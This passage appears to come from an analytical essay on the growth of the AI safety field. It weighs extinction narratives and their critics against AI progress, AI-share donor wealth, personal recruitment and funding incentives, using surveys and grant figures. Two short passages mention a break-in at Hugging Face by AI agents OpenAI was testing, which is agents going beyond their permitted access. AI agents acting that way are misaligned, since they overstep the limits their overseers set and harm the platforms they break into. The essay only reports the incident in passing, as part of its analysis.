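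The paper's title refers to the claim that a language model strings words together without understanding them. That claim proved a poor guide to what later models could do, and Williams gives it as an example of scepticism that ignores AI's progress. The paper's other claims, about energy, prejudice and misplaced trust, do not depend on it, because a model that can prove theorems may still reject job applicants unfairly.

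In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticised the pursuit of AGI itself. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they traced to twentieth-century eugenics. They also argued that AGI can't be properly tested for safety, because engineers test a product against a description of what it should do, and nobody can write one for a machine meant to do everything. They recommended building systems for well-defined tasks instead.

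The historical argument has some support, since the field was close to transhumanism when early donors such as Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were funding it. But an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. The engineering argument is stronger, and many people who fear extinction would agree with it. Gebru and Torres would use it to stop companies from building AGI, which MIRI also wants.

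Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argued in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) that the safety community sustains itself through online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, which reinforce one another. For instance, a forum introduces newcomers to the field's ideas, and a career adviser directs them to jobs where they produce research that forum members then discuss. Members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations bring their moral convictions as well as their claims about AI. Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey fits this description, since respondents most often named university groups and 80,000 Hours as influences. But other fields also recruit through conferences, mentors and prizes. The study helps explain how the community grew, but it doesn't settle whether the community's beliefs are wrong or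 whether its money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination.

### What 4,260 AI researchers worried about

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London draw on the sociology of technology to argue that a few powerful voices have distorted the debate. Based on MacKenzie's certainty trough, they predict that people who work on AI should be less certain about it than those one step away. They also argue, citing Ahmed and colleagues, that most surveys ask researchers for predictions, which hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are.

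They invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take part in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. These are some of the answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
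| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues treat the last figure as a corrective to the safety field's focus on distant and speculative risks. The figure shows that few researchers chose extinction as their main worry, but bias, a central concern of Gebru and Bender, scored only about one point higher, so the same reasoning would count against prioritizing bias. Respondents could name only one main worry, and a person can think extinction deserves serious research without worrying about it most.

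The survey is a weak test of the certainty trough because it did not include investors or company heads, who might be expected to belong there. Researchers were more optimistic than the British public, with 87% saying AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Their beliefs about the future were associated with their present concerns. Of the 51% who agreed that AGI was inevitable, about 5% named existential risk or alignment as a concern, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable. Who enters the field also matters, since 8% of women named bias as a concern but 4% of men did.

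### Grants for work on present harms

Research on fairness in AI received public funding before *Stochastic Parrots*. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation and Amazon agreed to spend up to $10 million each on it over three years. When Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021, the Ford and MacArthur foundations gave it $1 million each. That year Open Philanthropy added $46.9 million to its commitment to CSET alone.

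Larger sums followed. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms and on using AI in the public interest. In 2025, a coalition called Humanity AI pledged $500 million over five years to give people more say in how AI develops. The table compares these sums with grants from the largest AI safety funder.

| Source of money | Amount | Period |
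|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation and Amazon, fairness | up to $20 million | three years from 2019 |
| Ford and MacArthur, to found DAIR | $2 million | two to three years from 2021 |
| Ten foundations | over $200 million | announced in 2023, no period given |
| Humanity AI | $500 million | five years from 2025 |
| Open Philanthropy, safety, security and field-building | $168 million | 2024 |
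| Coefficient Giving (the same funder), same areas | $351 million | 2025 |

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. The 2023 and 2025 pledges should not be added together, because Ford, MacArthur and several other foundations took part in both. Humanity AI also covers subjects such as education and culture, so not all of its money will go to reducing harm.

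Safety therefore received more philanthropic money, at least in the last two years, but that does not show that it took money from work on present harms. Ford and MacArthur had long supported civil rights and public-interest work, while Open Philanthropy came to AI through its interest in global catastrophes. Grants for present harms also did not shrink after warnings about extinction became prominent in spring 2023. Ford had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 for five years in 2021. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million for three years, almost four times as much per year. However, foundations take months to approve grants, so Ford may have partly decided on the second grant before the warnings, and nobody knows how much it would have given if the public had heard only about bias.

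The effect on recruitment is harder to trace. There seems to be no equivalent of Open Philanthropy's career surveys for people who work on fairness or surveillance, so there is no good estimate of how many of them *Stochastic Parrots* brought into the field. During the public warnings about extinction in 2023, Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, gained Twitter followers faster than before, which suggests that the warnings also gave their critics an audience.

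### Testing the distraction claim

In 2023, critics often repeated the claim that fear of extinction from AI distracted from present harms. Whittaker called this fear a "ghost story" that hijacked attention from the problems regulation needed to solve. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that playing down existing harms shifted resources and legislators' attention. In an editorial, the journal Nature told its readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes and disputes that editorial.

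The claim that warnings about extinction take money from work on present harms depends on whether total funding is fixed. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI, all of it on discrimination. If the warnings persuade it to move $3 million to preventing extinction, work on discrimination loses $3 million. If they instead persuade it to raise its AI budget to $15 million and spend $3 million of that on preventing extinction, work on discrimination gains $2 million.

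Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on public opinion in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to read five news items about existential risks, five about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, or to read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later experiments also asked how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

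The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment concern about AI's capacity for immediate harm rose by 0.18 points. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

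One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

These experiments measured public concern, not funding. Participants can rate two dangers as equally serious, but a foundation cannot give the same dollar to both. Participants also gave their ratings right after seeing a few headlines, whereas officials and donors may hear the same warning for years.

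Extinction may in any case attract less public attention than more concrete harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. We can infer little about budgets from this finding, because a narrative that fails to mobilise the public can still persuade a few rich donors or ministers.

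Governments have limited time, but their agendas give mixed evidence on whether attention to catastrophe displaces attention to present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models. At the UK's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered harm to democracy, rights and equality. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with those other harms.

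The complaint returned in September 2026, when Sinha (2026) wrote in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the month's debate, as they had about once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development. One trigger was an Anthropic researcher who resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The other was a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. Unlike the predicted catastrophe, the break-in had already happened, so it does not fit neatly under either speculative risks or present harms.

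## AI progress, donor wealth and personal contacts as rival explanations

While these narratives spread, AI improved rapidly, some donors became much richer, and people already working on safety recruited their friends. Any of these could have produced much of the field's growth, even if nobody had written a famous book or scenario.

### A date that moved by 13 years

AI researchers' own timelines shortened sharply around the time ChatGPT appeared. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares two AI Impacts surveys of people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The first had 738 respondents in the summer of 2022, and the second had 2,778 in October 2023. AI Impacts asked when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and told respondents to consider feasibility rather than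 adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060 in the first survey and by 2047 in the second.

Neither date is simply the middle answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

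The wording of the question also affects the answers a great deal. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. In 2023 the first group's forecast reached 50% in 17 years and the second group's in 34, a bigger difference than the 13-year shift between surveys. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, which sounds almost the same, the date was 2116. But AI Impacts used the same wordings in both years, so they do not explain the shift. Even the longer 2023 forecast, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37.

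The shift in forecast dates in 2023 looks like a response to progress, since the date had moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022. But 2023 also brought the open letter calling for a pause and a widely signed statement about extinction, so respondents had heard new warnings as well as seen new systems. Their answers about danger help to separate these two explanations. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, reports that the median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. If the warnings had caused the shift in dates, they would probably have increased the estimated danger too. This evidence is only suggestive, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and the median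 can stay at 5% despite small changes in opinion.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and titled its summary *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel of experts, called LEAP. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that one quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave at most 30%. The institute first presented another survey answer as a stronger claim than it was, reporting that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It corrected the report after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the panel had estimated how many of its own members would later choose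 "rapid" as the best description of events.

People who build AI expect much faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at Anthropic and 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. On tasks that suit AI, 59% of the staff said it cut the time they needed to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. Direct experience could therefore explain part of the gap in expectations. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, where they hear the same view from colleagues and may own shares.

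### Most forecasters expected too little

A narrative can also persuade people because events support it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had overestimated it a little. Todd suggests that a good rule would have been to expect whatever company leaders predicted within six months to take six to 18 months.

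| What people were forecasting | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who expected more than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of programming task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
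| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median in the December 2024 survey of researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd also underestimated the pace of AI progress. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. However, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI diffuses slowly.

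Todd is not neutral, since the results support his own side. He co-founded 80,000 Hours and argued in a March 2025 article that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But the Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern on a test of hard programming problems. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

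In early 2025 the website AI Digest invited people to forecast that year's AI progress. Their median date for AI that outperforms people at every mental task was 2030, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a joint analysis of the results, describes the survey as tracking something like the worldview of *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the forecasters were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. People who expected such AI soon therefore predicted the year's technology fairly well, but they overestimated how much the public would come to care about AI. This suggests that believers in a timeline narrative can overrate its influence.

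These results can help explain why someone took short timelines seriously in 2026, but not why Musk gave $10 million in 2015 or why Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016. Donors at that time had DeepMind's early successes and the opinions of people they trusted. Progress alone was also not enough to make people work on safety, since thousands of researchers watched the same systems improve and most continued with other subjects. Benchmark scores don't show that progress is dangerous, so these researchers may have needed a narrative that argued it was.

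### Shares in the companies safety researchers worry about

A donor's spending on AI safety can grow without any change in the donor's beliefs about AI timelines. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, including $1 billion in shares of an AI company. It gives away 5% of its wealth each year, or $500 million, and a fifth of that, $100 million, goes to AI safety. If the shares rise tenfold, the foundation has $19 billion and, under the same rules, gives $190 million a year to AI safety.

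Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provides most of Coefficient Giving's money. It is in a similar position because it holds shares in Anthropic. Many other potential donors own shares too. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company had pledged 5% of its shares to charity, worth $75 billion at that price, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. A small fraction of this money would exceed what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

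Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. She argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on how highly investors value them. For example, Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents, relies on Coefficient's money. A fall in AI share prices could therefore reduce funding for safety research even if everyone still expected AGI within three years.

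Donors' wealth explains how much they give better than which causes they choose. Peter Thiel's fund profited from the sale of DeepMind, but Thiel appears to have stopped funding AI safety the next year. Anthropic's founders may also choose causes other than AI safety. Jared Kaplan recalls that when he and Dario Amodei were both doctoral students, they once spent a car ride discussing which charities could do the most good. That conversation suggests their philanthropy began with friendship and an interest in charity rather than a forecast about AI.

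AI wealth depends partly on timeline narratives. Investors value a company partly on its expected earnings, so someone who believes in AGI by 2030 will pay more for shares in the company likely to build it. Aschenbrenner's fund made that bet openly. A story about near AGI could therefore raise share prices, make donors richer and increase safety budgets without changing any donor's mind. But actual revenue also supports share prices, and investors can value that revenue without believing in AGI.

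### Growth by word of mouth

Personal contacts alone could have produced steady growth, without a bestseller, breakthrough or new donor. The number of safety workers rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. If every ten workers bring in four more each year, after allowing for those who leave, 400 people become 560 after one year, 784 after two and 1,098 after three.

A narrative's effect should appear as a change in the growth rate, such as six new recruits per ten workers after a famous scenario. Two counts are not enough to detect such a change. The model also assumes that somebody can pay the recruits and that they find the field convincing once a friend introduces them to it. Contacts and narratives often work together, as when somebody handed Marius Hobbhahn *Superintelligence*, so a recruit may need both.

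### Funders who pay for forecasts

Money can also affect which forecasts people hear. In July 2019 former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor argued in the LessWrong post *The AI Timelines Scam* that predictions of near AGI attract more funding than predictions of distant AGI. Researchers and organisations therefore have a reason to favour early dates whatever the evidence. One precedent Taylor cited was the Fifth Generation project, which American advocates had used to argue for their own funding.

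The same incentive could operate within AI safety. A funder that expects AGI soon pays forecasters, career advisers and student groups, who persuade new people. Some of those people become experts, and the funder then cites expert opinion as a reason to spend more. Coefficient Giving's $68 million grant to Epoch AI illustrates the connections between such groups. The three-year grant is more than double Coefficient's support over the previous four years and will help Epoch roughly triple its capacity. In 2025, 80,000 Hours relied partly on Epoch's analysis when it called AGI by 2030 plausible. Coefficient directs newcomers to 80,000 Hours and says that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner.

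None of these steps requires anyone to be dishonest. Epoch publishes data that others can check, and a funder that expects rapid change has good reason to pay for measurements of it. In response to the charge that surveys please funders, AI Impacts says that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to alter the results. To reduce bias, its staff also spend about $100,000 on paying respondents, which suggests that they do not want a biased answer.

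That reply addresses the charge of corruption better than the charge of selection. Funding may be easy to find because funders already think the subject is important, and people who think it unimportant rarely apply. But the survey has some protection against selection bias. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation and received answers from 15%. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and expected human-level AI sooner, so in this respect a more representative sample would have given an earlier date.

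Open Philanthropy's record also fits poorly with the circularity argument. Cotra's 2020 median was about 2050, and the 2023 essay contest, by Yudkowsky's account, rewarded only arguments for later dates or lower risk. These results would be surprising if the organisation was paying for support for short timelines. Todd's comparison also shows that most forecasters erred in the opposite direction from the one Taylor's argument predicts. The incentive remains, and the nearest dates for AGI may still prove too early, but this evidence makes it less likely that funding alone created the belief in rapid progress.

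### The record year by year

If narratives caused the growth, the growth should have come after them, and AI progress and richer donors should not fully explain it. The table shows the evidence since 2020, with a dash where there is no comparable figure.

| Year | Narratives and forecasts | AI advances | Safety workers | Safety share of papers | Largest funder's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
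| 2020 | Cotra's median of about 2050 | GPT-3 | — | 0.7% | — |
| 2021 | *Stochastic Parrots* | — | — | 0.7% | — |
| 2022 | Cotra's median moves to about 2040 | ChatGPT | 400 | 1.0% | — |
| 2023 | Warnings about extinction; researchers' date moves to 2047 | GPT-4 | — | 1.5% | — |
| 2024 | *Situational Awareness* | Models that reason step by step | — | 4.2% | $168 million |
| 2025 | *AI 2027*; *AI as Normal Technology* | Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad | 1,100 | 6.1% | $351 million |
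| 2026 | *AI 2027* team's dates move earlier | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | — | 8.3% | over $1 billion expected |

The evidence for narratives and personal contacts is strongest before 2020. From 2015 to 2019, donors paid for the Future of Life Institute's grants, OpenAI's first safety partnership and CSET. A general shift among AI researchers cannot explain this funding, because the date they expected for human-level AI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. Later respondents expected 15 of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey to take longer than the 2016 respondents had. The donors were responding to something that had not changed most researchers' forecasts, which may have been Bostrom's argument, DeepMind's successes or conversations with a few trusted advisers, among other things.

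The jump in papers in 2024 fits better with AI progress as the explanation. Work on many of those papers would have begun in 2023, soon after ChatGPT gave researchers a new kind of system to study. But the extinction warnings also came in 2023, so the timing cannot separate the effect of progress from that of the warnings.

A general boom in AI research could explain only a small part of the growth in safety papers. Safety papers rose from nine in 2019 to 744 in 2025, an 83-fold increase, while all accepted papers rose about 4.5-fold. If safety's share had stayed at its 2019 level, there would have been about 41 safety papers in 2025. The other 700 or so came from the rise in that share, which might be explained by a narrative, a donor's money or the fact that language models are easy to study and visibly misbehave.

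Some of the money for preventing AI catastrophe would probably have arrived even without predictions that AGI was near, because AI had become important. Funding for work on AI's present harms also grew, from small grants around 2021 to Humanity AI's $500 million pledge in 2025, although supporters of that work mostly reject those predictions. The comparison is imperfect, since foundations may have funded work on present harms partly to answer the warnings about extinction.

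### The puzzle of 2025

During 2025, several prominent forecasts shifted to later dates while Coefficient's commitments doubled. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a later update raised the estimate to 75%. At 65%, the jump from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. If budgets simply followed such forecasts, safety spending should have slowed.

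Grantmaking delays could explain spending in both 2025 and 2026, but only if they were long in the first year and short in the second. A grantmaker may need months to find a project, investigate it and get approval, so a grant made in 2025 may reflect what people believed in 2024. But if the delay were always about a year, the later dates forecast in 2025 should have held back spending in 2026, when Coefficient expected it almost to triple. If the delay were always a few weeks, the earlier dates published in April 2026 would fit that year's spending, but the later dates of 2025 would not fit that year's doubling. A shorter delay in 2026 is plausible because Coefficient sped up its decisions in between, to as little as 12 days for one grant.

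Coefficient may also have paid little attention to these changes. Moving from 2028 to 2030 matters a lot to someone defending the *AI 2027* scenario, but both dates are far earlier than Cotra's published estimate of 2050. A funder that had planned around her estimate could still have been shortening its own timeline in 2025. The current leader of Coefficient's AI safety and biosecurity work also took over around early 2025, and a new manager can change a budget even if forecasts stay the same.

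The annual totals also overstate how quickly spending grew. They measure commitments, and a multi-year grant presumably counts in full in the year Coefficient makes it. Epoch's $68 million, for example, comes to about $23 million per year of work.

Coefficient's biosecurity grants grew just as quickly as its AI commitments. They rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, a slightly larger proportional increase, and then to over $150 million so far in 2026. More money, faster approvals or the new manager could explain the growth in both programmes. But a shorter AI timeline could too, if grantmakers expected AI to make it easier to create a pandemic.
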